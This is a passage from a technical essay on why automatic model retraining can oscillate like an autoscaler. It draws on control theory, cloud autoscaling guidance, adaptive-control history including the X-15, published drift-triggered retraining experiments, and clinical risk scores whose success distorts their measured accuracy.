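$$u_{k+1} = u_k + K\,(y_{\text{ref}} - y_k),$$

where *u* is the number of machines, *y* is their average processor load and *y*_ref is the target. The gain *K* is negative because more machines mean less load on each. They chose it with a linear model, which predicted almost no overshoot.

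In the test, the workload rose from 1,000 to 1,650 client threads after ten minutes, and the controller added a second machine and then removed it three times. Lim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the load on a single machine rises almost with the square of the work. By that curve, 1,650 threads would load one machine to about 71 percent, or two machines to about 18 percent each. The target was about 52 percent, judging by the limits they report. No whole number of machines comes close to that target, so the error never disappears and the integral controller keeps acting on it. Repeated overshooting of this kind is called hunting, and cloud providers call it flapping.

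The linear model missed this because it treats the number of machines as continuous. Lim, Babu and Chase explain it with a simpler case in *Automated Control for Elastic Storage*. The controller calculates that the load requires 1.5 machines and rents 2. The load on each machine then falls far below the target, so the next calculation returns the number to 1, and the cycle starts again.

A dead band can stop the cycle, but its proper width depends on the size of the cluster. A second machine doubles the capacity, whereas a hundred-and-first adds 1 percent. A band wide enough for two machines therefore wastes many machines in a large cluster, and a band narrow enough for a hundred causes flapping in a small one. The 2009 paper proposes proportional thresholding, which narrows the band as the cluster grows:

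$$u_{k+1} = \begin{cases} u_k + K(y_h - y_k) & \text{if } y_k > y_h \\ u_k + K(y_l - y_k) & \text{if } y_k < y_l \\ u_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The upper limit *y_h* equals the target. The lower limit follows from a condition on removals: the controller should remove a machine only if the load on the others would then stay at or below *y_h*. For a cluster of *n* machines with the fitted load curve, this gives

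$$y_l = y_h\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{1.947}.$$

The lower limit is 26 percent of the upper limit for two machines, 45 percent for three, 81 percent for ten and 98 percent for a hundred.

With this rule, the controller added the second machine once and kept it until the workload fell again. In another test, the workload rose in stages to 3,200 threads and then dropped to 2,450. Proportional thresholding then removed the third machine, while a controller with a fixed band kept it although two were enough. Both tests lasted less than an hour and used at most three machines. They demonstrate the mechanism well but cannot show how much money the rule would save in a large cluster.

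A similar restriction applies to retraining when an operator chooses between stored models, as in the earlier example of a service that alternated between a 20-minute and a 29-minute forecast. The removal condition suggests that, before restoring an old model, the operator should estimate whether the mismatch it causes would trigger a switch back. This estimate requires the response coefficient, whereas Lim and colleagues could measure their load curve on one machine.

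In the storage paper, a new machine cannot help until the system has copied data to it, and the copying slows the service. A controller that ignored this would measure no improvement, or even a decline, and would add more machines. Lim and colleagues therefore suspend the scaling controller until the copying ends. In their main test, the workload on ten machines rose by 35 percent. The controller added one machine, and response times rose by an average of four seconds during the copying, then fell below the three-second target. A new model can also perform worse at first, for instance while users get used to different recommendations, and a monitor that counted this period could trigger another retraining.

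### Current guidance on cooldowns and stabilisation windows

The autoscalers now in common use contain several of these safeguards. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the guide to a widely used system for running software in containers, gives the following rule for the number of copies, or replicas, of a program:

$$\text{desired} = \left\lceil \text{current} \times \frac{\text{measured value}}{\text{target value}} \right\rceil,$$

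where the brackets mean rounding up. The autoscaler checks every 15 seconds by default and does nothing if the ratio is within 10 percent of 1. Before removing replicas, it looks back over the last five minutes and uses the highest number it calculated in that time. It adds replicas without such a wait, since too few replicas harm users while too many only cost money.

If the load divides evenly among the replicas, this rule corrects the error in one step. With a target of 50 percent and one replica at 56 percent, it gives 1.12, which rounds up to two. Each then runs at 28 percent, and the rule still gives two. On the web servers that Lim and colleagues tested, load rises faster than the amount of work, so the rule would switch back and forth between one machine running at 71 percent and two running at 18 percent each. The five-minute window would slow this flapping without ending it, just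 as a cooldown leaves the pole of a retraining loop unchanged.

The default tolerance does not depend on the number of replicas. *KEP-4951*, a Kubernetes proposal to make the tolerance adjustable, gives the example of 100 replicas with a ratio of 1.07. The rule calculates 107 replicas, but the autoscaler skips the change. Proportional thresholding would be much stricter at that size. Recent versions of Kubernetes let users set the tolerance for each workload, with separate values for adding and removing replicas.

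Amazon Web Services (AWS) now advises customers not to use cooldowns or the simple scaling rules that depend on them. AWS's *Scaling cooldowns for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* describes a cooldown as a wait, 300 seconds by default, that lets the effect of one change appear before the next. AWS usually recommends target tracking instead, which adjusts capacity to hold a measured quantity at a set value and uses a warm-up period rather than a cooldown. According to AWS's *Set the default instance warmup for an Auto Scaling group*, the autoscaler counts machines that are still starting as part of the capacity when it calculates how many more to add, so it can respond to a further rise in demand without duplicating those machines.

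A retraining service could count corrections in progress in the same way. In the earlier example with outcomes two weeks late, roadworks added ten minutes to the drive, and the first retraining raised the forecast by 5.6 minutes. With *b* = −0.8, that correction should remove 1.8 × 5.6 ≈ 10 minutes of mismatch. If the service subtracts those ten minutes from readings that predate the new forecast, it does not retrain again. If a road closure then raises such a reading to 14 minutes, the service can act on the remaining four at once, whereas a cooldown would make it wait. Unlike a cooldown, this method needs a good estimate of *b*.

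Microsoft Azure's autoscaler predicts the effect of removing a machine before doing so. *Flapping in Autoscale* gives an example with two rules, which add a machine above 50 percent load and remove one below 30 percent. One machine at 56 percent triggers an addition, which leaves two at 28 percent and triggers a removal. The autoscaler calculates that the removal would return the load to 56 percent, so it postpones it. It does not check additions this way, because it prioritizes having enough capacity.

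These safeguards are not a proof of stability. Quattrocchi, Incerto and colleagues note in *Autoscaling Solutions for Cloud Applications Under Dynamic Workloads* (2024) that Amazon and Google keep their target-tracking algorithms secret, so customers cannot calculate a stability margin. Their own controller adjusts a running container's share of processor time every second, in small fractions of a processor, which avoids the coarse steps and most of the delay. In simulations and tests on Amazon's cloud, it usually struck a better balance than the commercial autoscalers between keeping response times within limits and using few resources.

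### Controllers that learn while they act

An autoscaler usually follows a fixed rule. Adaptive controllers are closer to retraining pipelines, because they re-estimate their own parameters from data gathered while they act. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field to the 1950s, when engineers wanted autopilots that could handle a wide range of speeds and altitudes. An early method, the MIT rule, adjusts a parameter θ in the direction that reduces the squared error *e*:

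$$\dot\theta = -k\,e\,\nabla_\theta e.$$

Here *k* sets the learning speed, and the gradient ∇ gives the effect of the parameter on the error. The rule is gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Engineers soon found that it could make a system unstable, especially when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter was long enough.

A second difficulty is that a constant forecast does not reveal how drivers react to it. Suppose the main-road forecast has settled at 25 minutes and every drive takes 25 minutes. The true values, *s* = 45 and *b* = −0.8, fit these data exactly. So do *s* = 25 and *b* = 0, which would mean nobody reacts to the forecast, and *s* = 62.5 and *b* = −1.5, which would mean full retraining is unstable. More weeks at 25 minutes would not distinguish these cases. Control engineers say such data lack persistent excitation, meaning the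 inputs vary too little to determine all the parameters.

Inputs that vary can also give a wrong estimate if they depend on earlier outcomes. Under full retraining, each week's forecast is the previous week's driving time. If nobody reacts to the forecasts but driving times in successive weeks have a correlation of 0.8, a regression of driving times on forecasts still gives *b* = 0.8. More data make this estimate more precise but don't correct it. The same problem arises whenever engineers fit a model to records from a running feedback loop, because the controller responds to the same disturbances that the engineers are trying to separate from its effects.

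In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the resulting conflict, which he called dual control. As Annaswamy and Fradkov explain, a controller has to probe the system enough to learn about it, but act cautiously enough to keep it stable and well controlled. Deliberately varying a navigation service's forecasts, as described earlier, is an example of such probing.

Without probing, an adaptive loop may burst, meaning it runs quietly for a long time and then oscillates for no obvious reason. Suppose an operator keeps re-estimating *b* and always chooses the step 1/(1 − *b*), which would correct the whole deviation at once if the estimate were right. On the road with *b* = −1.5, the proper step is 0.4. While the forecast is steady, noise can move the estimate almost anywhere. Once the estimate rises above −0.25, the step exceeds 0.8 and the loop becomes unstable. The growing swings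 then provide informative data that bring the estimate back to about −1.5, and the forecast settles until the estimate wanders off again. Because the loop loses its stability margin during the quiet period, an operator who looks for an outside cause just before the outbreak will not find one.

### The Rohrs counterexample and the X-15

By about 1980, control theorists had proofs that certain adaptive controllers were stable. In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that such controllers could fail when the real system differed slightly from the model in the proof. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, repeat one of these examples. The designer assumes a system that responds with a time constant of one second:

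$$\frac{2}{s+1}.$$

(Here *s* is the variable that engineers use to describe responses in continuous time, not the stable signal.) The true system contains an additional, much faster part:

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The additional part delays the response by only about 0.13 seconds. The simple model is stable under negative feedback of any strength, but the true system's loop becomes unstable when the feedback gain exceeds about 17.

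In a 500-second simulation by Rosa and colleagues, an adaptive controller started with a feedback gain of 0.65 and received a constant command while a small sine wave disturbed the measured output. Its learning rule changed the gain in proportion to the error multiplied by the output. Because the disturbance was part of both, their product was positive on average even when there was nothing useful to learn. The gain therefore kept growing, and the output eventually oscillated out of control. This resembles the earlier case of a false alarm whose noise also enters the training data.

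Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the remedies into those that make the commands vary enough to keep the data informative and those that change the learning rule, an approach they compare to regularisation in machine learning. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues limit how far the parameters can move and prove that all signals then stay bounded for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the one in the Rohrs example. Rosa and colleagues warn that very wide limits can leave the system unstable, while very narrow ones can make it perform badly.

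NASA's X-15 research aircraft, which first flew in 1959, was one of the first aircraft with an adaptive controller, the MH-96. The programme made about 200 flights and was largely a success, but on 15 November 1967 an X-15 crashed and its pilot died. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, using a detailed simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. The simulation reproduced the aircraft's abnormal behaviour, which supports the view that the adaptive controller contributed to the accident. They also used the case to design a controller with a stability proof. The study is weaker evidence that this new design would have saved the aircraft, since its designers knew in advance which failure it had to survive.

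The X-15 had flown safely many times with the same controller. A retraining pipeline with a long record of successful updates may likewise never have run under the conditions that would make it unstable, such as a sudden rise in the number of people who follow the model's predictions.

### Neural networks in the control loop

In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) tested a controller whose learned part is a neural network. The experiments simulate a single joint, like that of an exoskeleton, which becomes stiffer in large movements. A simple fixed controller first guided the joint through small movements for 150 time steps. Lippi trained a small network on the errors that remained, then used it to assist the fixed controller during large movements.

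With the network's parameters frozen, the joint went out of control in 64 of 100 runs. Lippi compares the different versions on the other 36:

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Fixed controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
| With continued learning and a cap on each correction | 0.004 |
| With continued learning that is too slow | 0.710 |
| With fast learning and no cap | 19.3 |

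The result for fast learning agrees with the limit on the step size. Lippi proves that learning converges if its rate is below 2/*L*, where *L* is the greatest curvature of the loss, provided that the joint settles much faster than the network learns. The limit in the affine retraining model, 2/(1 − *b*), has the same form. The result for slow learning is less certain because its variance is about 14, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the average.

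Lippi attributes the frozen network's failures to its own influence on the joint, which moves into positions that the training data did not cover. But the task changed at the same time. The network was trained on small movements, in which the extra stiffness hardly matters, and then had to assist with large ones, so it might have failed even if its own actions had changed nothing. Having the frozen network assist with the original small movements would help separate the two causes. Operators face the same ambiguity when a model's accuracy falls just after release.

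A classical adaptive controller with a simpler structure stayed bounded and had an error of 0.0062. The best network's error was slightly lower, at 0.0044, but the network needed a carefully chosen learning rate. In every version, the fixed controller also kept running underneath. A retraining service can copy this arrangement by letting the learned model adjust a simple forecast within a set range, which limits the damage a bad update can do.

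### Supervisors that reject unstable controllers

Some engineers leave the learning method alone and add a supervisor that can reject its results. Ng and Kim, in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, explain why the supervisor cannot judge each controller separately. They describe two controllers for a system with two variables. Deviations are multiplied at each step by one of these matrices:

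$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0\\ 10 & 0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 10\\ 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each controller is stable on its own, with poles of 0.9. The first passes ten times the deviation in the first variable to the second variable, and the second controller passes ten times the deviation in the second variable back to the first. If the system alternates between them, a deviation grows about a hundredfold every two steps.

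Ng and Kim's supervisor therefore tests each proposed controller together with the ones used recently. It accepts the new controller only if the controllers' combined effect over a set number of steps shrinks every possible deviation. Ng and Kim prove that the system then stays bounded whatever learning method produces the proposals. In their simulation, the learning method proposed a switch at every step, but the supervisor allowed one only about every 140 steps, and the system became stable.

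An operator who alternates between two training procedures, perhaps a quick weekly update and a full monthly refit, cannot assume that the combination is stable just because each procedure is stable on its own. Alternation can cause instability in models with several parameters, though not in a single forecast, because two factors smaller than 1 always have a product smaller than 1. Ng and Kim's test is hard to apply here because it requires the exact equations of the system.

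The supervisor that Rosa and colleagues propose evaluates a controller without such equations, using the size of the system's recorded inputs and outputs. After a trial period, these must have shrunk by a set factor, apart from a fixed allowance for disturbances. Otherwise, the supervisor removes the controller from the list of permitted ones. When the list is empty, it restores all the controllers and gives each a longer trial and a larger allowance. In the Rohrs example, this procedure found a stable controller after two switches.

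If the trial is too short, the supervisor may reject a good controller before its benefits appear, but a longer trial leaves a harmful controller in charge for longer. A retraining pipeline produces a new model each time it runs, so removing one model from a list achieves little. The supervisor would have to reject the procedure that produced the model, for instance by forbidding steps above 0.5 after a full step had made the swings grow.

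Both supervisors guarantee only that the system stays bounded. This is valuable for an aircraft but less useful for predictions, because a bounded forecast can still oscillate indefinitely. A supervisor for retraining should therefore test whether the changes between successive models are shrinking.

### Tuning a loop that allows few experiments

Excessive gain, late readings and uninformative data can destabilise a retraining loop for the same reasons they destabilise a server, but the retraining loop is much harder to tune precisely. The Notes team had a reading every minute, or 1,440 a day. A service that retrains weekly would need almost 28 years to observe as many updates, and drivers would not behave the same way throughout. Its step therefore has to work for a range of possible responses.

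If the operator knows only that *b* lies between −3 and 0, and outcomes arrive before the next update, a step of 0.4 gives poles between −0.6 and 0.6. Every update then shrinks the deviation by at least 40 percent, whatever the true value of *b*. This is the best worst case that any fixed step can achieve over this range. If outcomes arrive one deployment late, the loop is stable at *b* = −3 only if the step is below one third.

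A server also has a target load that the controller cannot influence. An engineer who wants 50 percent can tell that 90 percent is too high. A retrained model has to match outcomes that may depend on its own predictions, so a self-fulfilling prediction can move to the limit of its range while its mismatch with outcomes falls to zero. Because adding web servers does not attract the visitors who would keep them busy, the server and autoscaler records do not test the runaway that the affine model predicts when *b* is above 1. They do support the predictions for overcorrection and delay.

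## Experiments with drift-triggered retraining

Live retraining loops update slowly, so researchers test retraining rules by replaying stored data. They feed a model months or years of logged data in chronological order and retrain it whenever the rule being tested triggers. This lets them compare many rules on the same events within hours, but the outcomes are already recorded, so forecasts made during the replay cannot affect them.

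### What a replay leaves out

Suppose a navigation service has a log of weeks in which drivers saw a 20-minute forecast for the main road and took 29 minutes. In a replay, full retraining moves the forecast to 29 minutes, and every later week in the log confirms it. On the live road, with *b* = −0.8, the next drive would take 21.8 minutes. The replayed update is

$$m(k+1) = (1-\eta)\,m(k) + \eta\,y_{\text{log}}(k),$$

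so if the logged outcome is steady, each update multiplies the forecast's distance from it by 1 − η. The response coefficient does not appear, which means that a replay in effect sets *b* to zero. No step up to 1 can then be unstable, and apart from noise, full retraining always looks best. On the live road with *b* = −1.5, full retraining leads to the limit cycle. A team that tunes its step size on a log is therefore likely to choose too large a step if its predictions defeat themselves.

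Other faults show up in a replay. Noise sets off false alarms whether or not anyone reads the forecasts, late outcomes can make a service correct the same error twice, and a rule that chooses between stored models can switch back and forth. The experiments below all use recorded data or artificial drift that the researchers fixed in advance, so they can reveal these faults but not instability caused by the model's influence.

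### Does faster retraining help?

Faster retraining helped in a test on delivery orders. Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2025), in *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms*, used records from a company that delivers parcels in 32 London boroughs. A separate model for each borough forecast the next day's orders in 15-minute intervals. Every evening a statistical test compared the day's 60 squared errors with a reference set of earlier ones. If the averages differed at the 5 percent significance level, an engineer received an alert, and approved retraining if the error was also high compared with its usual variation. The engineer also scheduled retraining around events such as bank holidays. The replay ran from August 2019 to March 2021:

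| Rule | Mean percentage error | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain daily | 23.0 | 49 |
| Retrain after a test-based alert | 25.4 | 12 |
| Use last week's orders, without a model | 28.3 | 0 |
| Retrain when the error exceeds 30 percent | 28.6 | 13 |
| Retrain every six months | 30.5 | 0.25 |
| Never retrain | 42.4 | 0.1 |

The test-based trigger gave forecasts nearly as good as those from daily retraining, with a quarter of the staff time. It retrained a typical borough's model about 80 times, or roughly once a week. The fixed 30 percent threshold took slightly more work and gave worse forecasts than repeating last week's orders.

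Some of those 80 retrainings were probably unnecessary. With independent errors and no real change, a daily test at the 5 percent level raises about 29 false alarms over the 582 days. The reference set can cause more alerts, because after each alert it is replaced with the errors that triggered the alert, which came from the old model. If retraining works, the next day's errors are lower than the reference, and the test can raise another alert because it detects differences in both directions. Only the engineer's check on the size of the error then prevents a pointless retraining. A fully automatic version would be more prone to repeated, unnecessary retraining, and this fault would appear in a replay.

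The company also uses its forecasts to set prices and place drivers. In live use, a high forecast could bring more drivers to a borough and so attract more orders, but Hu and colleagues could only test the forecasts against past orders.

The entropy-based trigger that Shikhman tested, described earlier, nearly matched retraining at every step in three of four domains, but one of these results is not very informative. The measure was log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happens. Always predicting 50 percent gives a loss of 0.693. When predicting whether a US share-index fund would rise the next day, the model had a loss of 0.698 with retraining at every step and 0.702 with the trigger. Both are slightly worse than always predicting 50 percent, so retraining had no useful accuracy to preserve. On Wikipedia page views, the trigger did slightly better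 than retraining at every step (0.638 against 0.646) with 2.7 percent as many updates. The summary of results gives no loss for a model that is never retrained, so we can't tell from it how much of this performance came from the trigger.

### Weighing the cost of retraining against the cost of error

Whether a retraining is worthwhile depends on its price as well as on the drift. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, measure a schedule's total cost over *T* periods as

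$$C = eN\Bigl(\alpha r + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{pe}_{i(t),t}\Bigr), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}.$$

Here *c* is the cost of one retraining, *e* the cost of one error, *N* the number of predictions per period and *r* the number of retrainings. The term pe is the error rate in period *t* of the model then in use, which was trained in period *i*(*t*). Suppose a retraining costs $5,000, an error costs $1, and the service makes 10,000 predictions a week. Then α is 0.5, and a retraining pays for itself if, for example, it lowers the error rate by five percentage points for ten weeks.

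They also derive an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the cheapest schedule. If a model trained one period later improves the error rate by at most *L*, that number is at most

$$T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}.$$

With α = 0.5, *L* = 0.005 and a year of weekly decisions, this allows up to 42 retrainings. Considering one retraining at a time gives a tighter limit. Suppose the new model is *g* weeks fresher than the one it replaces and stays in service for *h* weeks. It lowers the summed error rate by at most *Lgh*, so it can be worth its cost only if *gh* is at least α/*L*, here 100. The successive intervals *g* and *h* must then add up to at least 20 weeks, so at most four retrainings fit in the year. If such a service's monitor triggers retraining every week or two, most of the retrainings cost more than they save, even if every alarm reflects a real change.

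Regol and colleagues propose deciding whether to retrain by forecasting the error rates of current and future models and accounting for the uncertainty of those forecasts. Because a service may have only ten or twenty earlier models to learn from, they use simple methods such as linear regression. The inputs include the dates of training and use, the time between them, and measures of how far the data have shifted. Their method beat the existing ones on five real and two synthetic data sets. Standard drift detectors did well when retraining was cheap but triggered it far too often when it was expensive, because they do not account for its cost.

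This approach assumes that a model's error rate in each later period doesn't depend on which model the service deploys. Under that assumption, researchers can train a model for every period of a log and test it on all the later ones. But drivers on the main road respond to the forecast, so a table of error rates calculated from old trips would overstate the benefit of retraining there.

### Volatility as a cost

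Averages over a whole test can hide swings. Rahman and Tabassum, whose rule with two drift thresholds appeared earlier, count the swings as a cost. They define the volatility of a credit-risk model as

$$V = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\bigl(|A_t-A_{t-1}| + |C_t-C_{t-1}|\bigr),$$

where *A* is the AUROC and *C* is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted default probabilities and actual default rates. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen borrower who defaults than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, it would miss an update that raised every borrower's predicted risk by ten points, which the calibration error can reveal. Rahman and Tabassum replayed loans issued from 2010 to 2018 from a data set of 1.35 million, one year at a time:

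| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.0321 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.0422 | 9 |
| Retrain yearly | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.0309 | 45 |
| Two drift thresholds | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.0286 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average, but less steady than leaving the model alone would have. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that it overreacted to short-term noise. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the default rate varies randomly around a constant level with a standard deviation of σ. A forecast fixed at that level has errors of size σ, while one that copies last year's rate has errors of 1.41σ. Successive errors of the copying forecast also have a correlation of −0.5, so a forecast that is too high tends to follow one that is too low. An operator could mistake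 this for hunting caused by borrowers' reactions, although borrowers could not react in the replay.

The case for the two-threshold rule is weaker. Its volatility has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.026 to 0.069, which contains the interval for yearly retraining, from 0.028 to 0.066. The intervals are also doubtful, because the resampling places years side by side that were not consecutive. For the model that was never updated, the measured volatility lies outside its interval of 0.033 to 0.078. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the rule's thresholds from 23 distinct options using the same nine years on which they then judged it. An option with one fewer recalibration had a volatility of 0.0349, which is higher than that of the model that was never updated.

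A sudden improvement raises volatility as much as a sudden decline does. On a measure that counts only the years in which reliability got worse, yearly retraining scored 0.0138, better than the two-threshold rule's 0.0166. The replay also assumes that the lender knows every default by the end of the year, although borrowers may default much later.

### A test for thrashing

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) directly test whether a controller thrashes. Their controller estimates the type of drift from unlabelled data, then requests true labels for a small random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is 20 percent or lower, the controller chooses lighter actions such as recalibration. If it is higher, the controller passes cases to people and schedules either a return to an earlier model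 or a retraining. The cooldown is 400 steps for a return and 800 for a retraining, and labels arrive 50 steps late.

On a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, the controller reportedly kept the error rate within the limit at every step and recovered from drift in 62 steps, at a cost of 24.6 units. With retraining every 1,200 steps, the error rate exceeded the limit in nine steps, recovery took 96 steps and the cost was 41.5 units. Removing the controller's error bound lowered its cost to 18.7 units, but the error rate then exceeded the limit in seven steps. Heavy noise in the monitor raised the share of steps with an unnecessary action from 10 to 18 percent.

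To test for thrashing, Lamaakal and colleagues made drift in a stream of altered photographs come and go in a regular wave. The controller took unnecessary actions in 10 or 11 percent of steps, depending on the length of the wave, compared with 9 percent after a single sudden shift. They conclude that the combination of cooldowns, drift estimates and error bound prevents repeated overreaction. But the 800-step cooldown alone rules out frequent retraining, even if the controller's other decisions are poor. They don't report how many times the controller retrained in this test or how the other methods performed, so the effect of its decisions can't be separated from the effect of the cooldown. The wave also followed a fixed formula, so the controller's actions could not affect it.

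The reported numbers also conflict with the paper's definitions. Recovery time is the number of steps until the error rate is back within the limit, so a run that never exceeds the limit should have a recovery time of zero, not the reported 62. Continuous adaptation costs one unit per step, yet its total cost on the hospital images is 58 units, which would mean a stream of only 58 steps. The stated settings allow at most 64 labels per check, which makes the margin of error at least 31 percentage points by the paper's formula. The bound could therefore never fall to 20 percent, and the controller would pass every case to people. Unless these discrepancies can be explained, the figures are weak evidence that the method prevents thrashing. Checking a few true labels before a high-cost action is still a sensible way to filter out false alarms.

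### MAPE-K loops that switch and retrain models

*HarmonE* (Bhatt, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete MAPE-K loop around traffic forecasting. The loop chooses among a linear regression, a support vector machine and an LSTM neural network, which is the most accurate and uses the most energy. The monitor combines accuracy and energy use into a score and smooths it over time. A low score triggers a switch to another model. If the data have drifted too far, the loop looks for a stored model trained on similar data and retrains only if it finds none.

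A third trigger fires when energy use *E* exceeds a moving threshold τ:

$$\tau_{i+1} = \tau_i + \delta\,(E_{\text{ref}} - E_i).$$

The threshold falls while the service uses more than the reference energy *E*_ref and rises while it uses less. This allows short peaks but penalises lasting overuse. The rule accumulates past errors, as an integral controller does, so it can have the same problems. If no model uses exactly *E*_ref, the service can match it on average only by switching back and forth between models, like the autoscaler that needed one and a half machines.

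The threshold can also rise too far. Suppose the reference is 0.5, δ is 0.1, the light model uses 0.2 and the heavy one 0.9. If τ starts at 0.6, a hundred intervals with the light model raise it to 3.6. The heavy model can then run for 68 intervals before the trigger fires. Control engineers call this integral windup and usually prevent it by capping the accumulated value, but the published rule has no cap.

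Bhatt and colleagues replayed 14,500 five-minute readings from one road sensor in California and altered two stretches to imitate drift. The main results, in which R² measures accuracy and 1 is perfect, were:

| Approach | R² | Energy (mJ) | Adaptations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, never retrained | 0.901 | 32.9 | 0 |
| LSTM, retrained on a schedule | 0.909 | 45.4 | 4 |
| Switching without retraining | 0.845 | 24.3 | 13 |
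| Switching with scheduled retraining | 0.844 | 25.3 | 17 |
| HarmonE | 0.863 | 20.6 | 12 |

HarmonE used less than half the energy of the regularly retrained LSTM, but much of the saving came from running lighter models. The LSTM lost little accuracy even without retraining, so this test hardly shows whether HarmonE retrains at the right times. The 12 adaptations include switches and the reuse of stored models as well as retrainings. Readers can't tell from the count alone whether all 12 were useful or whether six were unnecessary switches and the other six reversed them.

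Bhatt and colleagues show when each adaptation happened but report neither settling time nor overshoot. They could have measured both, since they knew exactly when each artificial shift began. They also describe no minimum wait between adaptations. (The 20-minute cooldown in the paper is a pause between test runs to let the computer's temperature settle.)

In *Harmonica*, Halgatti, Biswas and colleagues (2026) turned the design into a reusable test bed that reads its data from local files. They repeated the traffic experiment and found an R² of 0.894 for HarmonE and 0.863 for simple switching. HarmonE used 49 percent more energy than switching, whereas in the earlier test it had used 15 percent less. The balance between accuracy and energy evidently depends on the set-up. Halgatti and colleagues write that the moving threshold avoids excessive adaptation, but they give no adaptation counts,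 settling times or overshoot to support this. Researchers could use the test bed to measure all three.

HarmonE is part of a project that plans to use HarmonE's forecasts to re-route traffic. Once the project does so, the forecasts will affect the readings on which HarmonE retrains. This could not happen with the stored readings from California.

### An experiment that could show the model's influence

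An experiment can detect instability caused by a model only if outcomes can respond to new forecasts in one group but not in a comparison group. A navigation service could use towns with separate road networks. It should randomly assign whole towns to each group, because drivers in the same town share roads.

In one group of towns, drivers would see every retrained forecast, and the service would retrain on their trips. In the other group, drivers would keep seeing the old forecast while the service retrained a hidden copy on their trips, with the same trigger, step size and label delay. The hidden copies would be subject to the same kinds of noise, seasonal change and late outcomes, but could not affect traffic. If the service kept retraining in both groups, noise, delay or outside drift would be enough to explain the repeated retraining. If it kept retraining only where drivers saw the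 new forecasts, the drivers' response to those forecasts would be the likely cause.

The service could also measure the pole by raising the forecast by two minutes for one week in a random half of the towns with live forecasts. With *b* = −0.8, drives there would become 1.6 minutes shorter. Under weekly full retraining, the next forecast would be 1.6 minutes lower than in the other half, then 1.28 minutes higher, then 1.02 minutes lower. Comparing the two halves cancels the effect of outside changes common to both, which would distort an estimate from successive retrainings in a single town. If each town's weekly average varies randomly by three minutes, 50 towns in each half give a standard error of 0.6 minutes. The first swing of 1.6 minutes would be detectable, but detecting the later ones would probably require repeating the experiment several times.

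A small change is enough for this test in the affine model, because the pole is the same for small and large deviations. With *b* = −1.5, full retraining would turn the two-minute change into swings of 3 and then 4.5 minutes, and the service could stop the test at that point. With a half step, the swings would be 0.5 and then about 0.1 minutes. Such a small change might not trigger a response that begins only at a cut-off. The service should also record the number of retrainings, the settling time and the overshoot for each rule.

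A simulation would be much cheaper than a trial in a hundred towns, but its designers would have to specify how drivers respond, which is what the trial would measure.

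## Simulations in which the model misleads its own monitor

Medical researchers have simulated this kind of response, with doctors acting on a risk score instead of drivers acting on a forecast. Their work reveals a fault that the comparison with servers does not predict. The more harm a risk score helps to prevent, the less accurate it appears, because a hospital checks the score against its patients' later outcomes, and a useful score changes those outcomes. Control theory normally assumes that a sensor may be noisy or slow, but that its errors do not depend on how well the controller works. This holds for a web server, whose log file still records the load correctly after a controller has brought it down to 50 percent.

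### How a prevented illness counts as a false alarm

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the patient's blood pressure then stays normal, the record shows a high predicted risk and no event, just as it would if the model had been wrong.

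Suppose the model assesses 1,000 patients and raises an alert for 100 of them. Without treatment, 60 of those 100 would develop low blood pressure, and so would 40 of the other 900. Doctors treat all 100 flagged patients, none of whom they would have treated otherwise, and the treatment halves the risk. Only 30 of the flagged patients now develop low blood pressure, which changes the measured accuracy as follows:

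| Measure | Meaning | True value | Value in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that are correct | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases that get an alert | 60% | 43% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases without an alert | 96% | 92% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of patients without an alert who stay well | 96% | 96% |

A trigger that fires when fewer than half the alerts are correct would now start retraining, even though the model identifies untreated risk as well as before and 30 patients have avoided harm. Only the negative predictive value stays correct, because the alerts do not affect patients who don't receive them.

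The usual protections against false alarms don't help here. Including more patients would make the wrong figure more precise, CUSUM would detect the apparent decline sooner, and a cooldown would only postpone the retraining.

Real records can be just as ambiguous. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model of hospital readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from 2018 to early 2022. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions may have begun to fall in the final year of that period. They note that this could mean that care had improved or that the model had begun to overestimate risk.

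### How large the error can become

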